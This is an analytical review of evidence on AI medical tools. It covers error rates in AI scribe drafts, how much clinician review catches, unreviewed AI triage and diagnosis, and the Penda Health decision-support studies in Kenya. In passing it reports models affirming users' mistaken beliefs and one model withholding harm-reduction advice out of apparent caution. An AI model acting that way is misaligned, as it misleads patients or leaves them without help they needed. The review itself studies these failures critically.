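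These additions are useful because the clinician knows things that are not in the recording, and error counts don't include this benefit of review. But the additions also make the signed note harder to audit. An auditor who finds an unsupported sentence can't tell from the recording whether the software invented it or the clinician knew it.

Emergency doctors seem to add much more to AI drafts than they remove. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used a scribe for 248 patients. The median draft had 168 words. Doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted nothing from at least half of the notes. The additions could mean that doctors repaired a lot of omissions, or just that they typed in examination findings they had never said aloud. The lack of deletions could mean that most drafts contained nothing false, or that doctors rarely removed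 what was false.

Edit counts also leave out drafts that clinicians throw away. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that 13,400 of 17,780 recording sessions in a network of emergency departments led to a signed AI-generated note. Some of the other 4,380 sessions were probably false starts, but if a doctor discarded a bad draft and wrote her own note, review worked as intended.

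There is very little evidence on whether clinicians edit less as the months go by. Taylor's pilot lasted two months, and Guo and colleagues did not measure trends. A decline in editing would also be hard to interpret, because the software might have improved, doctors might have learnt to say their findings aloud so that the scribe picks them up, or they might have stopped reading the drafts closely. Taylor recommends that hospitals monitor the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes for signs of a change in vigilance. This seems sensible, provided that someone reads the notes when those shares change.

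### Asking the physicians

Researchers can also ask clinicians how often they find errors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and was funded partly by the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, use the Nabla scribe, or write notes in their usual way.

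Physicians in both scribe groups said they found clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", averaging 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. They used the scribes in roughly 15,000 visits, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

This study has the best design in the field, but it was built to measure time and burnout. Its answers about inaccuracies cover only errors that physicians noticed and presumably corrected. Errors that everybody missed would have made the notes look more accurate than they were. The single adverse event is mildly reassuring, but a missing allergy causes harm only when someone prescribes the drug, which could easily take longer than two months. An event also counts only if somebody traces it to the note.

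### Signed notes compared with recordings

The obvious way to measure the errors left after review is to check signed notes against recordings of the visits, but researchers have hardly done this for AI-drafted notes. One obstacle is that scribe companies usually delete the recordings. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, add that companies have little to gain by publishing safety data, and that no regulator demands it for many scribes because they fall outside the rules for medical devices. They call the safety of scribes an urgent, unanswered question.

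The nearest substitute for direct evidence is an audit of dictated notes from before LLMs. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examines 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and compared all three versions with it.

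| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 21 | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists accounted for most of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%. They removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and physicians then removed 49% of those left. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI documentation tools, cites the same two percentages as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. But with an ambient scribe there is usually no transcriptionist, so the physician is the only reviewer.

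It's hard to say whether physicians would catch a larger or smaller share of the errors in an AI scribe's draft than they did in Zhou and colleagues' audit. In the audit, transcriptionists had already fixed the easy errors, so those left for the physicians were harder to catch. But the physicians had dictated the notes themselves and only had to recognise their own words, whereas a doctor who reads an AI-drafted note is checking sentences she didn't compose.

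The physicians seemed to concentrate on the more serious errors. They removed 49% of the clinically significant errors, compared with 29% of all errors. These are net figures, so they don't show whether the physicians introduced new errors.

### From catch rate to residual errors

A simple formula connects the errors in drafts to the errors in signed notes:

residual rate = draft error rate × (1 − share caught)

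In Taylor's pilot, 11.5% of the drafts contained a hallucination, which would be 115 in 1,000 notes. If doctors catch 30% of these, about 80 notes still contain a hallucination after signing (115 × 0.7 = 80.5). If they catch 90%, about 12 do (115 × 0.1 = 11.5). The table also includes a catch rate of 50%, close to that of Zhou and colleagues' physicians, and repeats the calculation for the 18% of drafts with an omission.

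| Share caught | Notes per 1,000 with a hallucination left | Notes per 1,000 with an omission left |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80.5 | 126 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 90 |
| 90% | 11.5 | 18 |

Raising the catch rate from 30% to 90% cuts the remaining errors by a factor of seven, while the best and worst of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested differed by a factor of two. If training or more time for review can raise the catch rate that much, a hospital that spends months choosing a product but only sends its doctors a one-line reminder to check their notes may have the wrong priorities.

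Clinician review may not be able to catch 90% of the errors. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, two annotators had only to look for errors, yet in a subset of 33 notes each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the disputed errors were minor changes to ordinary English words, so the annotators may have done better on the dangerous ones, but 90% still looks optimistic for a doctor with a patient waiting.

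The result also depends on the draft error rate, and Taylor's 11.5% is probably too low because it counts only the hallucinations the physicians noticed. If they noticed only half, the 1,000 notes would contain 230 hallucinations, and doctors who catch half of them at signing would leave 115, twice as many as the table shows.

A single catch rate for all errors is also too simple, because doctors may catch hallucinations more often than omissions. If they caught 90% of hallucinations but only 30% of omissions, about 12 notes in 1,000 would still contain a hallucination and about 126 would still have an omission.

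Finally, the share of errors caught has to use the same unit as the error rate. In the invented consultation, the doctor caught one of the three errors, but the note still contained the other two, so the number of faulty notes didn't change.

### Why errors survive a reading

Omissions are hard to see because, as O'Kane and colleagues explain, the reader has to recognise what is absent. A doctor can check a sentence by asking whether it is true, but if the note doesn't mention penicillin, nothing in it prompts her to ask about it. She has to compare the note with her own list of what it should contain, which is most of the work of writing the note.

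In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The speech recognition software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. The signed note still read like a normal prescription, but it had the patient taking an opioid around the clock.

Fluent prose hides errors in a similar way. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes some obvious errors made by an AI scribe at a Dutch-language cardiology clinic. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A doctor would notice these errors at once, but if the scribe had written a different heart drug at a normal dose, she would have had to remember the right one to catch the mistake. As the software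 improves, the obvious errors will probably disappear first, and reviewers will lose these reminders that the draft can be wrong.

Reading closely enough to catch plausible errors takes time. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which comes to an hour and a half a day for 20 patients. In the emergency department evaluation, doctors would need an estimated 3.1 hours to read all 248 drafts, or about 45 seconds each, which comes to 15 minutes for 20 patients. That is enough time to read a note but not to do much checking.

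Time spent reviewing notes reduces the time the scribe saves, which may be small to begin with. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, physicians using Nabla cut the time they spent in notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those using DAX showed no clear change. Physicians can always save more time by reviewing less, and nobody will notice right away.

A doctor's main advantage in reviewing a visit note is that she remembers the visit, but scribes may weaken that memory, as AHRQ suggests. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that writing a note is also part of thinking, because the doctor has to decide what matters and test her ideas about what is wrong with the patient. Researchers could test whether scribes weaken recall by comparing how much doctors remember of visits they wrote up and visits a scribe wrote up, but there seem to be no such experiments. Scribes could also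 improve recall, since a doctor who isn't typing can pay more attention to the patient.

Delay surely makes recall worse. The physicians in Zhou and colleagues' audit took a median of 23 hours to sign their notes after the transcript came back. Signing AI-drafted notes straight after the visit would be a simple precaution, though a doctor who is running late will find it hard to do.

### When editing costs more than writing

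If a draft needs enough correction, the doctor would be better off without it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 2026 news release, says that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own. That may be true, but the researchers didn't measure time, and the release leaves that to future work.

The release is based on *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). Of the 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians mentioned in the release, about 144,000 were training data. The three test sets contained 700 messages in total. No doctor used the drafts with real patients, because the hospital network doesn't allow it. Instead, an AI model compared each draft with a reply written by a clinician and estimated how much the clinician would have had to add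 and delete to turn the draft into that reply.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, drafted 43% of what the clinician wanted to write. Only 20% of the drafts' content was worth keeping. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two figures into a score of 0.26 and interpret it as a 26% reduction in editing. This assumes that deleting a sentence takes as much effort as writing one. Deleting is usually quicker, so the drafts may save more time than the score indicates, unless the clinician has to read the unwanted sentences carefully before deleting them.

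A draft can also score low without being wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, about as low as the best model's. Much of the editing is therefore a matter of preference, which is one more reason not to count edits as errors caught.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, says in Dartmouth's release that his colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when a physician has to edit less than 30% of the content, and that a physician who has to edit 75% may be worse off than starting from scratch. The best drafts in the study were much closer to 75% than to 30%.

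The drafts differed from the clinicians' replies most clearly in what they left out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three smaller models without special training or instructions did so in 2% of their drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for the clinicians. In one case, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician starting from that draft would have had to notice that a question was missing from a polite and plausible reply, and most of the physicians in Biro's simulation failed at that kind of task.

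## How safe is AI diagnosis or treatment advice that no clinician reviews?

The safety of unreviewed AI advice depends mostly on who collects the facts. Good models now diagnose about as well as physicians, and sometimes better, when a nurse or doctor has already questioned the patient and written up the case. Results are much worse when members of the public have to describe the problem themselves, at least with the older models that researchers have tested this way. Omissions are a risk as well as hallucinations, since an answer that contains nothing false can still be dangerous if it leaves out a question or an action that the patient needed.

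Nearly all of this evidence concerns potential harm. Researchers usually give a model old or invented cases and grade its answers, which puts no patient at risk but doesn't show how patients would have fared on the advice. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine, only 19 of which were randomised trials that followed real-world care as it happened. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that LLMs are not yet safe enough to triage patients without a clinician. Eight of the 13 authors work at Atman Labs, an AI company, and they are plainly making a case, but many of the limitations they list come from the papers they criticise.

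### Models that matched or beat physicians

The most impressive result comes from a study of 76 real cases from an emergency department in Boston. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the case notes to OpenAI's o1 model and to two experienced specialists in internal medicine. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists against the final diagnosis without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or an AI, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

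The table gives the share of cases in which the list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in 51 cases, while the two physicians were right in 42 and 38. At admission, when more information was available, the better physician was right almost as often as o1. The model dates from December 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well.

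The task was narrower than the results might suggest. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, complained about the phrase "emergency room decisions" in the press release. The model and the physicians gave second opinions on paper, and neither had to decide what to do with a patient in real time.

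The choice of patients matters even more. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), says the researchers drew their cases from patients the hospital later admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. This excludes everyone the hospital sent home, including anyone it should have admitted. A large part of triage is deciding who can safely go home, and this sample can't show how well o1 would do that.

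The model also didn't have to question anyone. At triage it received a nurse's notes, which included the patient's main complaint, vital signs, an urgency score and a presumptive diagnosis. A patient using a chatbot at home has only the first of these.

In a separate experiment with teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor has to consider, that appeared on each list at triage. The median for o1-preview, an early version of the model, was 92%, which was not significantly better than the physicians or the older GPT-4. This is arguably the paper's most relevant measure for advice that no clinician will check.

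In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ferber and colleagues tested an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, within electronic health records. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the test covered more than 500 emergency department cases, and the agent outperformed physicians on a matched subset of them.

The history in this study came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know what was wrong. A summary is therefore likely to include the details that turned out to matter and omit others. The researchers also excluded cases with incomplete documentation. They acknowledge that their simulated patient may give a more structured account than people do in a real emergency.

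### Confidence thresholds

A telemedicine study by Saenz and colleagues (2026) comes closer to unreviewed care. They evaluated an autonomous primary care system in 1,094 encounters without showing its conclusions to the clinicians. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where its confidence was above a preset threshold. In the excluded encounters, they matched in 87.0%.

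An AI system can reasonably limit its advice to cases where it is confident, provided that it passes the rest to a clinician, which is called escalation. How much this confidence threshold helps depends on how many patients it excludes and how many errors it lets through.

Suppose 1,000 patients use such a system and 80% of them clear the threshold. The 80% comes from a different product, made by the Israeli company K Health, which offers suggestions only when it is highly confident, or about 80% of the time according to Medical Economics (2025). With Saenz and colleagues' rates of agreement, the result would be:

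- 800 patients above the threshold × 3.7% disagreement ≈ 30 disagreements
- 200 patients below the threshold × 13.0% disagreement = 26 disagreements

The threshold sends a fifth of the patients to clinicians and removes nearly half of the disagreements from the unreviewed output. However, 30 of the remaining 800 patients receive a confident diagnosis that a clinician would not have put first, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 770.

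The threshold is better at stopping gross errors. It excluded 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one, but the other 17.9% passed with high confidence.

Agreement between the AI and a clinician does not prove that the advice is right, because both may have missed something like the unmentioned ACE inhibitor. The clinician may also be the one who is wrong when they disagree.

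The selection of patients is a bigger problem. Saenz and colleagues chose encounters about a single clinical issue, with a diagnostic impression definite enough for routine care. They excluded patients with several unrelated complaints or a broad, uncertain list of possible causes. If the definite impression was the clinician's, an autonomous system couldn't apply the same filter in practice, because no clinician would have seen the patient yet. The 96.3% figure therefore applies to patients whose problem turned out to be fairly clear, which patients don't know about their own problem when they open an app.

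Researchers often have good ethical reasons to choose lower-risk patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and a physician watched every chat. These precautions protected participants, but the screening also excluded the cases in which unreviewed advice would be most dangerous.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* covers 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Emergency physicians had assigned each patient an urgency level on arrival, and seven LLMs then assigned their own levels from the hospital's records. The best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same level as the physician in 61.7% of cases. One version of GPT-5 did poorly on every measure.

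This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the physicians could see the patients and the models couldn't, and physicians also disagree with one another about urgency. The agreement rate also combines cases a model rated too urgent with those it rated not urgent enough, though underrating urgency is far more dangerous. Still, 61.7% is far below 96.3%, and patient selection and the different task are probably among the reasons.

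### When the public supplies the facts

Bean and colleagues tested AI models with users who had no medical training in a randomised study of 1,298 participants (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024. When the researchers gave the models the full case descriptions, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but the figure fell below 34.5% when members of the public discussed the same kind of problem with them. People with an AI model did no better than a control group without one.

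Participants' conclusions were therefore at least 60 percentage points less accurate than the models' own answers. Some of this gap arose because participants left out details and the models didn't ask for them. But Sivanathan and colleagues note that the models often mentioned the correct condition during the chat, and participants then left it out of their final decision. A participant might have seen four possibilities and picked the wrong one.

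This second failure counts against offering the tool to the public, even if a developer could fairly blame the user, because patients act on what they take away from the conversation. A doctor who mentions a heart attack among several possibilities but lets the patient leave believing she has indigestion hasn't done the job.

The participants were also not ill, but working from case vignettes. *AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026) mentions this in its discussion of the study and concludes that chatbots are not ready to replace doctors. A person with a real headache can answer questions that a vignette doesn't cover, which would help. But she may also be frightened, in pain, or keen to believe that nothing is wrong. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

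More recent systems still seem weak at taking a history. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares primary care physicians with an "AI co-clinician" that can see and hear, using 30 simulated telehealth visits per group. The AI scored 73% for the quality of its list of diagnoses and 82% for its management plan, while the physicians scored 84% and 90%. With so few visits, these differences could partly be due to chance. The gaps were largest in empathy, checking what the patient knew and understood, and taking a thorough medical history. The history includes the "systems review", in which a doctor asks about each part of the body to catch symptoms that the patient hasn't thought to mention.

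A model that can't question the patient could still detect when it has too little information for a diagnosis. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, tested this with simulated headache consultations that varied in how patients communicated and how much information they gave. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models identified the correct diagnosis with 97.5% accuracy when given a complete history. As the information fell to 20% of the full history, the share of cases in which a model identified that it had too little information to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the list of possible diagnoses didn't get longer.

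With four-fifths of the history missing, the models still produced a decision about 86% of the time. A doctor with so little information would normally consider more possibilities and ask more questions. The consultations were synthetic, and real patients may leave out different things, but the finding fits with an earlier benchmark by Griot and colleagues (2025). They removed information needed to answer the questions, and almost none of the models flagged that it was missing.

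### A dangerous answer with nothing false in it

Sivanathan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A 41-year-old woman tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't say that it was the worst pain of her life, that it peaked within seconds, or that it began as she lifted a suitcase. These are warning signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill quickly.

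The tool doesn't request any of this information. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and, when prompted, lists subarachnoid haemorrhage as a possibility. It then advises that she doesn't need a lumbar puncture, a spinal fluid test that can detect such a bleed, and recommends routine follow-up.

Someone checking this answer for hallucinations would probably pass it. Tension headache and migraine are common causes of a headache that has lasted a day. The answer contains no invented symptoms and correctly represents everything the woman said. The advice about the lumbar puncture is wrong for her but defensible given her description. A grader who checked only whether the right diagnosis was on the list, as in the Boston study, might give the answer full marks.

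The mistake was to decide before asking, and a little arithmetic shows why that is so costly. A brain scan makes sense when

p × L > C,

where p is the chance of a bleed, L is the harm from missing one, and C is the cost and harm of an unnecessary scan. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a bleed is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. The patient should then have a scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 1,000, even though migraine is still by far the more likely explanation.

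Suppose that among people who report only "a headache since yesterday", 1 in 2,000 has a bleed. That is below the threshold, so the tool is right not to recommend a scan given the information it has. If the woman adds that the pain peaked within seconds, the chance might rise to 1 in 10, a hundred times the threshold. Her answer to a question about how quickly the pain peaked, which takes perhaps ten seconds, would then change the right advice from routine follow-up to emergency care.

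Sivanathan and colleagues blame the way developers train LLMs. A model first learns to continue text in the most probable way, then to give answers that people like. Neither step teaches it that missing a haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, or that a patient may have a symptom nobody has mentioned. They conclude that more medical knowledge alone won't solve the problem.

This explanation is plausible, but it proves less than they suggest. Developers can train a model to ask about red flags or have patients answer a fixed list of questions first. A tool that asked everyone with a headache how suddenly it began would have detected this woman's red flag. This is harder for patients with vague or multiple complaints, because no short list of questions can cover every illness. The case shows that an answer can be dangerous without being false, but not how often deployed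 tools give such answers.

### Needed actions that the advice leaves out

A model can fail to recommend something important even when it is given all the facts. The most detailed evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose current version includes tests from May and June 2026. It uses 100 cases in ten specialties, rewritten from requests for written advice that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists.

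The researchers listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. For a simple urinary infection, for example, a model should recommend a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, but not opioids or a trip to the emergency department. A model made an error of omission if it left out an action that scored at least 7, and an error of commission if it recommended one that scored 3 or less. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

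The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which Sivanathan and colleagues cite, omissions made up 76.6% of errors. Nearly all the models were better at avoiding harmful recommendations than at including all the necessary ones.

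Strict grading partly explains the rates. Wu and colleagues graded the answers with other AI models, which often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor might also leave out as not part of the question. Because all three physicians had to agree, the severe errors are less likely to be trivial, but their agreement doesn't correct for cases where the AI grader overlooked an action that was in the answer.

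In other respects, the benchmark made the task easier for the models. A primary care doctor had already seen each patient and written a clear question. The researchers picked cases with enough detail and added missing facts where necessary. The models therefore faced much less of the problem that Auger and Scott tested, but they still left out important actions. They also performed worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the medical history.

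Wu and colleagues also found that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model's advice was safer than that, and the best system's advice reduced the risk by more than 90%. This is a serious argument for unreviewed advice when a patient can't get an appointment for months. The argument is weaker if the patient could see a doctor this week, and weaker still if a reassuring answer leads them to cancel that appointment.

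Answers to patients' questions show a similar range. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of responses to 222 patient questions were unsafe, depending on the model. The models included GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3, so these figures may be out of date.

An average can also hide large differences between topics. The benchmark *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what an answer leaves out, from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several of the "golden hour" scenarios, but it averaged 3.2 over five attempts at one question about harm reduction, which usually means making a risky activity less dangerous for people who will do it anyway. Claude Opus averaged 0 on the same question. Perhaps GPT-5.2 is more cautious about such topics and withholds advice that the person needed. If so, making a model more cautious can make it less safe for some patients.

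### False details in the question

Hallucination remains a risk when nobody checks the advice, especially when the question contains something false. Omar and colleagues (2025) put invented laboratory values, physical signs or diseases into clinical prompts. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models accepted the invented detail and reasoned from it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and on what the researchers did to prevent it.

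MedMisBench, a larger test from 2026 with 10,932 items, had a similar result. The models' average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the researchers added a plausible falsehood to the questions. In both studies, models were most easily misled when the false claim sounded like authoritative clinical writing.

Patients who give a chatbot false details usually do so by mistake. They misremember test results and drug names, or repeat what a relative told them. False details can also come from the medical record. A scribe's mistake, like the aspirin allergy that Fox and colleagues found, appears there in the kind of confident clinical prose that misleads a model.

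A triage tool that relied on the false allergy would arguably not be hallucinating, because its answer would match the record. An automated check against the record would therefore miss the error.

Patients can mislead a model by playing down their symptoms. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user was distressed. This is worrying in a triage tool because people with chest pain often begin by saying it's probably just stress.

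### Asking before answering

Some evidence suggests that better questioning helps. In a randomised study of 13,917 people, cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, AI agents that systematically asked about symptoms before offering a diagnosis did better than agents that let the user lead the conversation. The agents that interviewed first also produced more accurate lists of possible diagnoses than clinicians who worked from the same dialogue. This is probably the most encouraging result for unreviewed advice, because participants had to supply the facts themselves.

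Telling a model to ask more questions may not be enough. In MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, prompting models to gather more history lowered their diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. A good question, such as how quickly the headache came on, can change what the patient should do next, but a poor one tries the patient's patience and can mislead the model.

The successful interviews mostly concerned everyday illness, so they can't show how the agents would handle a rare emergency. If one headache in 2,000 is caused by a bleed, a study of 2,000 headache patients would include about one such case. Researchers therefore have to add dangerous cases deliberately, usually as written vignettes. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 vignettes. These included emergencies such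 as testicular torsion, and some contained misleading cues. But a written vignette already contains the facts that its author thought important, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could get those facts from a patient. In *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem*, Van Oyen (2026) claims that current frontier models have persistent safety gaps, based on a benchmark that his company, Cortico Health, created.

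Any such test also has to count unnecessary alarms. A tool could catch every haemorrhage by sending everyone with a headache to the emergency department, but the woman with the suitcase would then have to wait longer to be seen.

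## Does clinician review make AI diagnosis and treatment advice safe?

Clinician review makes AI diagnosis and treatment advice only partly safe. In the most detailed study of AI advice in ordinary care, clinicians in Kenya followed more than half of the software's harmful recommendations. They also used its advice to reduce more risks than it added, so reviewed advice may well be better than none. But a randomised trial in the same clinics found no clear difference in how patients fared.

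### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship, see most of the patients and can diagnose and prescribe without a physician. In early 2024, Penda added an "AI Consult" button to its record system. After writing up a patient, an officer could press the button, and OpenAI's GPT-4o would comment on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. The officer could then revise the plan or ignore the comments.

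In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of Kenyan physicians to judge 1,469 of these encounters from July to September 2024. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major safety concern. The AI's most common errors were recommending an unsuitable drug and omitting a serious diagnosis. In 67 of the 115 cases (58%), the clinician's final record reflected at least part of the potentially harmful advice.

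In 1,000 such encounters, the AI would give harmful advice in about 78, and clinicians would adopt it at least partly in about 46. Clinicians caught about 42% of the harmful advice, which is between the shares that physicians caught in Biro's simulated messages and in the old audit of dictated notes.

Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice had led to an adverse outcome, but 67 patients are too few to rule out a risk of harm as high as about 4%. Nearly nine in ten of the patients were also under 40, and the most common complaints were respiratory. An unnecessary antibiotic for a young adult's cough usually does no visible damage, but the same rate of bad advice might do visible damage on a ward of frail patients.

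Most of the harmful responses contained no hallucinations. The panel found hallucinations in only 50 responses, so at least 65 of the 115 harmful ones had none. The panel also judged that 99% of the responses followed local guidelines, so following guidelines is a poor measure of safety.

The panel's estimate of harm depends heavily on its standard for what counts as harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes an earlier audit in which Penda's own quality team scored the AI's output in 99 cases and found nothing unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be less than one in a thousand. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but more likely the two groups disagreed about what counts as harmful. One physician raised ten of the panel's 37 major concerns.

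### Did clinicians prefer the bad advice?

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). If so, clinician review would filter out harmful advice less well than choosing at random which advice to follow.

The comparison is probably misleading, though. The researchers re-examined the major cases and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, but had to change her plan to adopt beneficial advice, and clinicians changed nothing in 62% of encounters.

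A clinician who requested the AI's advice but never read it would keep her first answer every time. She would appear to accept the advice whenever it endorsed her mistakes and reject it whenever it corrected them, which would look like a strong preference for bad advice. Real clinicians were more attentive than that, but a tendency to keep their first answer could still explain much of the gap between 58% and 22%.

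It also means that the AI probably added less harm than the 46 adoptions per 1,000 suggest, because some of those patients would have received the same wrong treatment without it. The researchers re-examined only the major cases, so the 78 minor ones may have been different. The AI's endorsement can still cause harm if it stops a clinician from reconsidering.

The table converts the study's main counts to rates per 1,000 encounters.

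| What happened | Per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| The clinician's first notes raised a safety concern | 372 |
| The AI gave potentially harmful advice | 78 |
| The final record reflected harmful advice | 46 |
| The clinician used the AI's advice to remove or reduce a risk | 80 |
| The clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful advice | 246 |

The clinicians' own plans were a much more common source of risk than the AI's advice. Clinicians used the advice to reduce a risk in 80 encounters and adopted harmful advice in 46, so the advice did more good than harm if the risks were about equally serious. They lost more by ignoring good advice, which they did in 246 encounters, than by adopting harmful advice.

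### What clinicians gained from correct advice

The best argument for AI advice with clinician review is that clinicians make mistakes too, and review gives them a chance to correct those mistakes. Penda rebuilt AI Consult around this idea in January 2025. It now runs in the background and checks the record each time the clinician finishes a section. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern. For a serious concern, it opens a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

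Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Per 1,000 visits, about 55 fewer had a diagnostic error and 72 fewer had a treatment error.

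OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the written records. AI Consult flags gaps in the record as well as bad decisions, so clinicians who used it may have written better notes about similar care. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, where a clinician who asks a question but doesn't write down the answer appears not to have asked it.

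Soon afterwards, a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tracked outcomes for 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers in Penda's clinics. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

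After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the result was also compatible with odds 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, presumably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, for example, treated 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

This trial doesn't contradict the earlier study. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 10. If treatment errors caused every failure and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, as Korom and colleagues' figures suggest, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 to about 17. The trial was far too small to detect that difference. Its estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit and a large increase in failures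 are both unlikely.

Six patients died during the trial and 27 needed hospital care, but independent reviewers didn't attribute any of these events to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial couldn't detect rare harms.

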